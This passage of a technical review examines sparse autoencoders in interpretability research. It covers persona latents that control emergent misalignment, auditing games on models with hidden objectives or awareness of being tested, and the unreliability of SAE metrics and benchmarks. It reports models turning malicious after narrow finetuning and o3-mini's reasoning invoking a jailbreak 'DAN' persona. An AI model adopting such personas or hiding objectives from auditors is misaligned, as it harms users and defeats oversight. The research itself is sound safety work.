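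About 4,000 of the SAE's latents have no description, perhaps because Goodfire removed many that concerned harmful content. Anyone using this SAE to look for harmful behaviour could therefore miss it.

Both HypotheSAEs and this toolkit use the SAE to label text efficiently with thousands of properties. The latents must correspond to properties people recognise, but they need not match features that a language model uses in its own computation, so these successes do not solve the validation problem.

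### Persona features

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, finetuned only to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by finetuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. The finetuning data contained no general malice, so it was unclear what the model had learned.

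The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining data. They gave 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers to the model before and after finetuning, and ranked the latents by how much their average activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents. For the most promising ones, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents that most strongly controlled misalignment.

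Turning up the most effective of these, the "toxic persona" latent, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the finetuned models. The latent was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and its activity on a single prompt was enough to distinguish those models from the aligned ones. In some cases it signalled a problem before tests of the model's answers did, and the researchers propose using such latents as an early warning during training.

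After the researchers rewarded o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for giving bad answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak. These references largely match the interpretation of the latent, and they support it with evidence that does not depend on the SAE.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. It improved the design by comparing a model finetuned on harmful advice with one finetuned on good advice in the same field, rather than with the model before finetuning, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out.

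Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases in activity had no apparent connection with alignment. The researchers read the descriptions and chose about 30 candidates per model, mainly latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Only 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when turned up, and a latent's rank by increase in activity did not predict its effect. But turning up one latent for a harmful jailbreak persona made Gemma 3 27B give misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after finetuning.

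For three of the models, they also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from the same top 200. The table gives the highest misalignment rate that each latent reached without making more than 10% of the answers incoherent, averaged over latents:

| | Chosen by description | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

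Reading the descriptions clearly helped, even though most of the chosen latents did nothing. The comparison also rules out the possibility that strong steering with almost any latent makes a model misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that such controls are mandatory, because overlapping features can make an unrelated direction appear to have an effect. It also extracts its persona directions before any misaligned model exists. This makes them better candidates for a cause, because a direction found by examining a misaligned model might only describe the result of the finetuning.

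Vetter and colleagues then tested where the personas come from. They searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful latents, and found stories about villains and domination. Finetuning on these documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but finetuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The format or the machine-written style evidently matters as well as the content, which reading the top documents alone would not have shown.

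Vetter and colleagues cite several studies that found persona or misalignment directions without SAEs, including one in which models finetuned on different subjects converged on similar directions. The SAE added a set of separate candidates, with text that people could read to interpret them. Wang and colleagues also restored alignment after the insecure-code training without needing an SAE, by finetuning on 200 harmless examples.

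### Audits

In Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, once researchers had identified the model's awareness of being tested as the target, an ordinary steering vector suppressed it at least as well as SAEs did.

In an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams identified the objective, but they used SAEs along with searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

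### Discovering and acting

Peng and colleagues explain the conflicting results with SAEs by distinguishing between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones. In probing, steering and unlearning, the researcher supplies the concept, and simpler methods have usually won. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the information that SAEs lose and to the training of language models to follow instructions, which makes prompting hard to beat. In exploration, the researcher is looking for the concept, and most of the simpler methods cannot list candidates. A concept is "unknown" here if the researcher cannot say beforehand that it answers the question. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

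Peng and colleagues' two main positive examples are HypotheSAEs and an Anthropic study that traced how a model composes a rhyming couplet. Right after the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it", latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active, which suggests that it had already planned the end of the next line. Anthropic's researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have had some success with known concepts too.

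They also argue that faulty latents are less of a problem for exploration. If a latent misses half the headlines that express surprise, a classifier built on it will be poor. But a researcher who has read the latent's description can have people or a language model label the headlines for surprise, and no longer needs the latent. This argument holds for claims about text but is weaker for claims about a model's internals, where the usual test is to steer with the latent's own decoder direction. If that direction mixes several features, researchers cannot tell from the test which of them causes the effect. The evidence for persona features is more convincing than most findings of this kind because the models' written reasoning supported the same conclusion.

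The evidence for the distinction is thinner than the evidence against SAEs on known concepts. Peng and Movva are lead authors of both the argument and HypotheSAEs, its best-measured example. Logistic regression did about as well as SAEs at finding flaws in datasets, which is also a form of discovery. Few studies report how many leads they followed before one worked. Smith and colleagues, for instance, do not say how many latents they inspected before they noticed the question marks. The exceptions are HypotheSAEs, where 25% of leads failed, and the work of Vetter and colleagues, where 80% did.

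Checking leads also cannot reveal what the SAE missed, because a concept with no latent never becomes a lead. Even the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs. A social scientist can accept this, because 15 good hypotheses are useful even if the method missed 15 more. But a safety auditor usually wants to know whether a model has any dangerous tendency, and a search that finds none is reassuring only if the SAE would probably have had a latent for such a tendency. Researchers can estimate that probability by planting many correlations and hidden objectives and reporting how many the SAE fails to find.

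## Reconstruction and interpretability scores, and what they failed to predict

Exploring a model with an SAE works only if the latents cover what the model represents and their descriptions are accurate. Testing this with planted objectives is slow, and people who design SAEs want a number they can compute after every training run. They have mostly used two scores, which measure how closely the SAE reconstructs the activations and how well a written description of a latent predicts where it fires.

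### Measuring reconstruction

The simplest measure of reconstruction is the squared error $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2$, averaged over tokens. It depends on the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation and its reconstruction quadruples the error, so values for GPT-2 and Gemma can't be compared directly. Explained variance avoids this problem by dividing the error by the variance of the activations.

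Neither measure shows whether the missing part affects the language model's predictions. For that, researchers use loss recovered, which compares how much the predictions worsen in two cases, when the reconstruction replaces the activations and when the activations are removed. The GPT-4 SAE scored 98.2% on this measure.

The result depends on how they wipe out the activations. Replacing activations with their average does less damage than replacing them with zeros, so the same SAE gets a lower score. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give both versions for a series of SAEs on GPT-2 small, all with an L0 between 35 and 44:

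| Latents | Squared error | Loss recovered, against zeros | Loss recovered, against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 0.915 | 0.876 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 0.965 | 0.949 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.980 | 0.970 |

The smallest SAE has 768 latents, one for each dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream. People mainly want an SAE to find more features than there are dimensions. This one has too few latents to do that, but it still recovers 91.5% of the loss.

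Explained variance is similarly insensitive to rare features. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and is present on one token in 1,000. It contributes about 0.001 to the variance of the activations. If the total variance is 10, missing this feature completely lowers an SAE's explained variance by only 0.0001. An SAE could miss thousands of such features and still have a respectable score.

Squared error is at least a steady measurement. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and scored each at 28 points during training. Squared error separated the four more clearly than any other quality score, with much less noise between checkpoints. It reliably registers small improvements, which helps explain why designers kept optimising it.

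The improvements did not carry over to other tests. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that newer designs brought no statistically significant gain in probing across 113 datasets. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs reconstructed synthetic data well but recovered few of its features.

### Computing an interpretability score

The interpretability score is computed with the same steps that Cunningham and colleagues used on Pythia. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and describes the latent. A language model then uses that description to predict the latent's activity on new passages.

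Researchers give the predicting model different tasks. In the original version, it estimates the latent's value on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In detection scoring, it identifies which passages contain a token where the latent fires. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the tokens marked in each passage are ones where the latent fires. Smith and colleagues had it estimate the latent's highest value in each passage, in coarse steps, and scored the resulting ranking of passages. A useless description scores about 0 by correlation and about 0.5 by AUROC in detection or fuzzing, so 0.6 can be quite good as a correlation but rather poor as an AUROC.

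The simpler tasks made it affordable to score whole SAEs. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes an open tool for this, estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

### Averages over latents

Papers usually report the mean score of a random sample of latents. This mean counts every latent equally, however often it fires. Suppose 990 of an SAE's 1,000 latents score 0.9 and each fires on 0.1% of tokens, while the other 10 score 0.1 and each fires on half of all tokens. The unweighted mean is 0.89.

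On an average token, though, about six latents are active, and five of them are among the uninterpretable ten. Anyone who picks a sentence and looks at the active latents will mostly see those. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend also weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by the share of tokens $p_i$ on which it fires:

$$\bar s = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{990 \times 0.001 \times 0.9 + 10 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{990 \times 0.001 + 10 \times 0.5} \approx 0.23$$

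They also describe an extreme case in which an SAE uses a few latents to copy the whole activation and all the rest to detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens. This SAE would reconstruct perfectly and have an excellent unweighted mean interpretability score, because the pair detectors are easy to describe and vastly outnumber the other latents, even though they would contribute nothing to the reconstruction.

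In Smith and colleagues' SAEs, the plain mean interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, but the weighted means fell as L0 rose for nearly every design. This fits the idea that sparser codes have cleaner latents. The exception was the JumpReLU SAE with the extra penalty on frequent latents, which became more interpretable again at high L0 for reasons Smith and colleagues could not explain. At every sparsity level, latents that fired often tended to score worse than those that fired rarely.

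### Weak firing and missed cases

Weighting does not help when an individual latent's score is misleading. A description based only on a latent's strongest examples can miss what the latent does when it fires weakly, as many latents do most of the time. The Arabic latent in the one-layer transformer, for example, was much less specific when it fired weakly. Newer procedures reduce this problem by sampling examples from the whole range of activity.

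Missed cases are harder to detect. Suppose a latent fires on half of all mentions of watermelons. The describing model is given only the mentions where the latent fires, so it writes "watermelons". The test mixes passages where the latent fires with random passages where it doesn't. Random text almost never mentions watermelons, so the description predicts nearly every passage correctly, and the latent gets a high score even though it misses half of the mentions.

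Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this directly. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. They deliberately left out a written description of the latent. When they had included one, the new passages activated the latent less often, apparently because the descriptions were too general. Leaving out the description also means that a low score cannot be the result of poor wording in it.

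They applied the test to a Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. With only ten passages per latent, some of the 82 probably scored low by chance. A latent that fires 70% of the time would fire on five or fewer of ten passages about 15% of the time, but almost never on two or fewer.

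The passages that failed to activate a latent may have been poor examples written by GPT-4.1 mini. To check, the researchers had people compare 62 of them with real examples, without knowing which were which. The raters judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate the latent.

About 6% of interpretable latents is not an alarming share, but the test is lenient in two ways. Tian and colleagues could not score rare latents or latents that stopped firing on shortened passages, which excluded 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. The new passages are also similar to the old ones, so a latent for "living room" that does not fire on the French phrase would pass easily if all its examples were in English, and a latent for words starting with S might pass despite never firing on "short".

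Sensitivity also fell as SAEs got wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, and they saw the same decline in seven SAE designs, including Matryoshka.

### Random transformers

The main problem with the interpretability score is the difficulty of checking whether it measures the right thing. Synthetic data can't help, because a planted feature is just a random direction, with no text for a language model to describe. Noise is a smaller problem. When Chanin recomputed the score five times for one Gemma Scope SAE, it averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of about 0.016 between two SAEs is probably real.

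An alternative is to train an SAE on a model that has learned nothing and see whether the score drops. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the vectors that stand for tokens. They also tested Pythia with its weights from before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise for every token, so that the same token had a different vector each time it appeared.

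On the largest model, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was often similar too. On the smallest model, though, the random versions scored noticeably lower, so the check becomes less informative as models grow.

A random network can produce interpretable latents because its activations still carry information about the input word. If a token's vector is a sum of directions $Dz$, with only a few entries of $z$ above zero, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $(WD)z$. This changes the directions but keeps the sparse strengths $z$, which an SAE can find. In Heap and colleagues' toy experiments, a small random network with ReLUs even seemed to make its inputs sparser. They leave open whether preserving sparsity or increasing it matters more in transformers.

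The latents did differ. In the random models, a latent typically fired on one or a few tokens, whatever the layer, whereas in the trained models, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference, because a description like "fires on the word *lemon*" is very easy to verify.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and there is good evidence that SAEs do learn something from them. In the chess experiments by Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, SAEs reconstructed the board far better from a trained model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its meaningful concepts are already sparse in the input. The tests also differ, because the chess network has to work out where the pieces stand from a list of moves, whereas a latent that only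 repeats the input can get a high fuzzing score.

This suggests using harder tests. *SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to audit predictions about clinical trials, compared them with random directions in the same layer. On a standard interpretability test, 46% of the latents and 20% of the random directions passed. On a harder test, 25% and 4% passed. The harder test separates the two much better, but random directions are a weak control. SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained with some weights frozen at random values score much closer to ordinary SAEs.

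### Two runs on the same data

In 2022, Conjecture's team treated agreement between SAEs as a sign of success, assuming that SAEs agree when they find the one correct dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested for such agreement with SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights and were trained on the same data in the same order.

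The latents of two SAEs were paired one-to-one, as in the MCC score, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The share was 42% for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight.

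Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and fired on fragments of mostly non-English words. Shared latents scored higher on average, so interpretability and reproducibility are related. But a high score does not mean that another training run would produce the same latent, and each run misses interpretable latents that others have.

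SAE design accounts for part of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK, but found more overlap between seeds when they used ReLU and Gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. Earlier work with smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared, and *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had also described its training runs as robust to the seed. So TopK, which displaced ReLU by reconstructing better, is also less reproducible. However, ReLU SAEs had some of the worst sensitivity in the tests by Tian and colleagues. Longer training also increased the overlap between seeds, while adding latents or letting more of them fire reduced it.

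Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the latents that reappeared across seeds contributed most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly fired on rare surface patterns in the text. Using synthetic data, they also showed that when a feature occupies a plane instead of a single direction, different SAEs can find the same plane but learn different directions to cover it.

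The triangle from the two-dimensional worked example shows how this would affect the count. Suppose one SAE covers a plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300. The nearest directions are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so all six latents count as unmatched even though both SAEs have found the same plane. Part of the 70% that Llama's SAEs did not share may be of this kind. SAEs would then be more consistent as maps of the activation space than the count indicates, but people label, steer with and write papers about individual latents, which are arbitrary in such a plane.

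### Whether a correct list exists

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into simpler ones). The disagreement between seeds counts against uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

Moving latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one tests whether the smaller one is complete. Latents that resembled something already in the smaller SAE tended to make its reconstruction worse, because it then represented the same information twice. Latents without a close counterpart tended to improve it, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. In a comparison of GPT-2 SAEs with 1,536 and 768 latents, 657 latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that fired on the phrase "make sure".

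Using a larger SAE doesn't necessarily solve this, because larger SAEs also had latents that looked like combinations of several latents from smaller ones, much like the "red circle" latents in toy models. To break these down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. For the Android operating system, it used latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

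The pieces are informative. Given only their descriptions, GPT-4o mini picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It is less clear whether they show that "Einstein" is not a unit for GPT-2. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so it left much of what distinguishes one latent from another unexplained. A model might also have a separate direction for Einstein and place it near those for Germany and science because the concepts are related. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they studied only two models and no very large SAEs.

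They advise trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. The two standard scores would instead favour the widest SAE one can train, because wider SAEs reconstruct better and, according to evidence that Tian and colleagues cite, also have more interpretable latents. Yet the wider SAEs in these studies had less sensitive latents and were less consistent from one training run to the next.

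How much this matters depends on what people wanted from SAEs. In the discussion of Smith and colleagues' post, Marks wrote that he had always treated them as a clustering tool, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, that could be useful without being exhaustive. He accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate inventory, for instance to check that a model contains nothing dangerous, had good reason to change their minds.

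| Score | What people took it to show | What researchers later found |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, explained variance | The SAE has found the model's features | SAEs explained 71% of the variance in synthetic data while recovering 7–9% of the features; better reconstruction brought no significant gain in probing |
| Loss recovered | The SAE keeps nearly everything the model uses | An SAE with one latent per dimension already scores 0.915 on GPT-2 small |
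| Mean interpretability score | The latents active on ordinary text are understandable | A few frequent, uninterpretable latents can dominate the text and barely change the mean |
| High interpretability score for one latent | The latent fires whenever its concept is present | About 6% of high-scoring latents missed at least half of closely similar passages |
| High interpretability scores for a whole SAE | The latents reflect what the model learned | SAEs on a random 6.9-billion-parameter model scored about as well |
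| Good results on both scores | The SAE has found the one correct list of features | Two runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their latents, and many unshared latents in the Pythia runs were interpretable |

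## Benchmark suites and random baselines: checking the metrics themselves

Researchers kept using reconstruction partly because it was convenient, while each alternative needed its own code and measured only one aspect of an SAE. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines eight tests in a suite that runs from a single script, with a target of one to two hours per SAE. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues consider a good trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE. SAEBench became the standard way to compare designs, and in 2026 two papers examined how well its scores measure SAE quality.

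### Eight tests in one suite

Four of the tests are loss recovered, an automated interpretability score, the absorption rate for first letters, and a version of the unlearning test on dangerous biology. The other four are sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP).

Sparse probing measures whether an SAE has concentrated a concept in a few latents. It chooses $k$ latents for each concept the same way the harmful-intent test does and trains a probe on them. Karvonen and colleagues focus on $k = 1$.

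RAVEL tests whether editing an SAE's latents can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, the SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris. After a good edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. The score averages two measures, cause (whether the intended fact changed) and isolation (whether the other facts stayed the same).

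SCR starts with a deliberately biased probe. Suppose the training examples are biographies of male doctors and of women in other professions. A probe for "doctor" can then rely on gender. The test sets to zero the $N$ latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the damage this repairs, on new examples where gender and profession are unrelated:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{fair}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

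Each $A$ is an accuracy, and $A_{\text{fair}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased data. If the biased probe scores 0.60, the fair one 0.90 and the repaired one 0.69, SCR is 0.09/0.30 = 0.3.

TPP uses one trained probe for each of several professions. The $N$ latents that matter most to one probe are zeroed, and the score is that probe's drop in accuracy minus the average drop of the others. If the nurse probe's accuracy falls by 0.15 and the others' by 0.03 on average, TPP is 0.12.

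SCR and TPP set latents to zero instead of steering with them, because turning up a few strong latents may change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many others. Zeroing removes a concept completely only if it includes all the latents that carry the concept.

### What SAEBench found

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, at the usual L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best on five of the eight tests: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But they reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The ranking of other pairs of designs also depended on the test. For example, Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than P-annealing SAEs but had more absorption.

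Wider dictionaries improved reconstruction and interpretability for every design but lowered SCR for most designs other than Matryoshka. The decline persisted when the researchers zeroed more than 20 latents, so it doesn't seem to occur only because 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger SAE. They suspect that feature splitting or absorption spread the concepts across several latents.

On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. The researchers think a model this small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work. If they are right, nobody can save compute by checking these tests on a small model before using them on a large one.

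Many scores depend strongly on L0. TPP and RAVEL scores were unexpectedly highest at L0 values above 400, while interpretability tended to be better at low L0. A new design can therefore seem better just because its SAEs have a different L0. Karvonen and colleagues recommend training each design at several L0 values between 20 and 200 and comparing the whole curves. They do not combine the tests into one score because the weights would be arbitrary.

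### SAEs with random parts

A high score on any of these tests is hard to interpret without knowing what an SAE that learned very little would score. Korznikov and colleagues built such SAEs by training ordinary ones with one part held at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder version, the decoder directions never change. In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder directions never change, so training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder. In the soft-frozen version, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

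The paper describes the random baselines as matching fully trained SAEs. The baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 for one-latent probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing on RAVEL. The paper concludes that these tests cannot certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features, and says explicitly that this is a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

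Those pairs use whichever baseline did best on each test. The full results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, are less even:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
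| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every test. The soft-frozen decoder equals it on editing but falls well behind on five-latent probing. The frozen decoder is close on probing but much worse at editing and reconstruction. The reconstruction gap also appears with JumpReLU SAEs, where the frozen decoder's explained variance is 0.58, against 0.85 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues improved the frozen decoder's reconstruction by drawing its directions to match the overall spread of Gemma's activations. When they drew the directions uniformly, its explained variance was 0.43.

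The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. At the limit of its freedom, a decoder direction is

$$w = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $r$ that training chooses. If $u$ points along a feature, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. By comparison, the best match among all 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would be about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within 0.8 of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. This shows that a soft-frozen latent almost certainly can't match a feature closely, but it can still learn a good deal about one.

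When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which leaves a learned component of at most 0.31, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 and the one-latent probing score from 0.66 to 0.64. The editing score therefore does not need accurate decoder directions, and that part of their criticism is valid. But a component of 0.31 is still more than three times the best random match.

The baselines also differ in which half of the SAE they randomise, and some tests depend on only one half. Chanin, who helped build SAEBench, shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE so that every latent had the wrong one. The sparse probing and automated interpretability scores did not change, since both depend only on when latents fire. Freezing the decoder is a weak check on these two tests because the encoder can still learn. Freezing the encoder is a better check, and it left only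 about 30% of latents with an interpretability score above 0.7, while the trained SAEs averaged 0.90. The frozen-encoder SAE's one-latent probing score was 0.64, close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw coordinates of the residual stream.

The random scores are still uncomfortably high. With five latents, the frozen encoder's improvement over guessing was about two thirds of the trained SAE's. Chanin got nearly the same proportion from an SAE whose weights were all random. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

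RAVEL has a high floor for a different reason. An edit that changes nothing fails completely on cause and succeeds completely on isolation, so it should score about 0.5. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance, and its probes did no better than guessing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. In a later layer of Gemma, nearly every SAE, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The baselines match the trained SAEs there mainly because none of them can edit much. In the middle layer, the trained SAE scored 0.72, while the frozen-decoder SAE scored 0.55, close to the score for an edit that changes nothing.

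Across all the baselines, two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on one-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With three training runs per version, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal. Training appears to improve these scores, but by much less than their absolute values suggest. For example, a probing accuracy of 0.72 should be compared with a baseline's 0.64, not with 0.50 or zero.

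### How much a score varies by itself

In a May 2026 audit, Chanin tested six of SAEBench's scores, including a newer version of sparse probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets rather than the original five. He ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the test's random seed, so any variation in the scores was noise.

To compare two SAEs that have each had one run, he multiplies the standard deviation $s$ of those five scores by 3.93:

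$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\cdot s\sqrt2 \approx 2.78 \times 1.41 \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

The $\sqrt 2$ accounts for noise in both scores, and the factor of 2.78 gives 95% confidence when the noise is estimated from only five runs. A difference below this threshold could easily be due to chance.

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
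| Original sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

Suppose a new design scores 0.144 on TPP with 50 latents zeroed, while the old one scores 0.094. The new score is more than 50% higher, but the gap of 0.05 is well below 0.083. By the same formula, two runs on one unchanged SAE would differ by at least 0.05 about one time in six, so the result gives no reason to prefer the new design.

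With $S$ runs per SAE, the threshold falls to $t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\cdot s\sqrt{2/S}$. Chanin gives this as roughly $1.6s$ for three runs and $1.0s$ for five, but his formula works out to about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$. For this TPP score, the recalculated thresholds are 0.048 and 0.031, so a gap of 0.05 would barely exceed the threshold with three runs per SAE.

This threshold covers only noise in the test. Training the same design twice also gives two different SAEs, and that variation can be larger than the test noise. Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka that differed in one setting, three times each. On only seven of 34 scores did the differences between variants clearly exceed the noise. Four of those scores measured reconstruction or the share of live latents, two came from the 113-dataset test and one was RAVEL's average. On nine scores, including the standard versions of SCR and TPP,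 a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training. This would often happen by chance if the four variants were equally good, but someone who trained each variant only once would have reported one of them as the best.

### Checking the scores against a known answer

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. He trained 35 SAEs of five designs and compared how each test ranked them with how they ranked by MCC, which measures how well decoder directions match true features one-to-one. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text, so he could not check them this way.

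| Rank correlation with MCC | Fewest latents | Intermediate | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500 zeroed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 zeroed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The probing row covers single features common enough for the SAEs to learn. Sparse probing tracked quality reasonably well, but with 16 latents nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99 on these features, so their scores barely differed. TPP was unrelated to MCC at its standard setting of 10 latents. At higher settings, it correlated with MCC more strongly when the task used features too rare for the SAEs to have learned than when it used common ones, which should not happen if TPP measures how well the SAEs learned the features.

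At its standard setting of 10 latents, SCR ranked a perfect dictionary, whose decoder holds the true directions and whose latents fire exactly when they should, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Without that dictionary in the comparison, SCR looks acceptable at this setting. Chanin doesn't isolate the cause, but an obvious candidate is that a perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted feature, so zeroing ten also deletes eight or nine that the probe may need. An SAE that spreads the feature over ten latents loses less of what the probe needs. This would also explain why SCR ranks better SAEs lower when it zeroes 500 latents.

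SCR's correlation with MCC also varied with the kind of data. It ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 across three variants of the synthetic model, though these figures are rough because each variant had only five trained SAEs.

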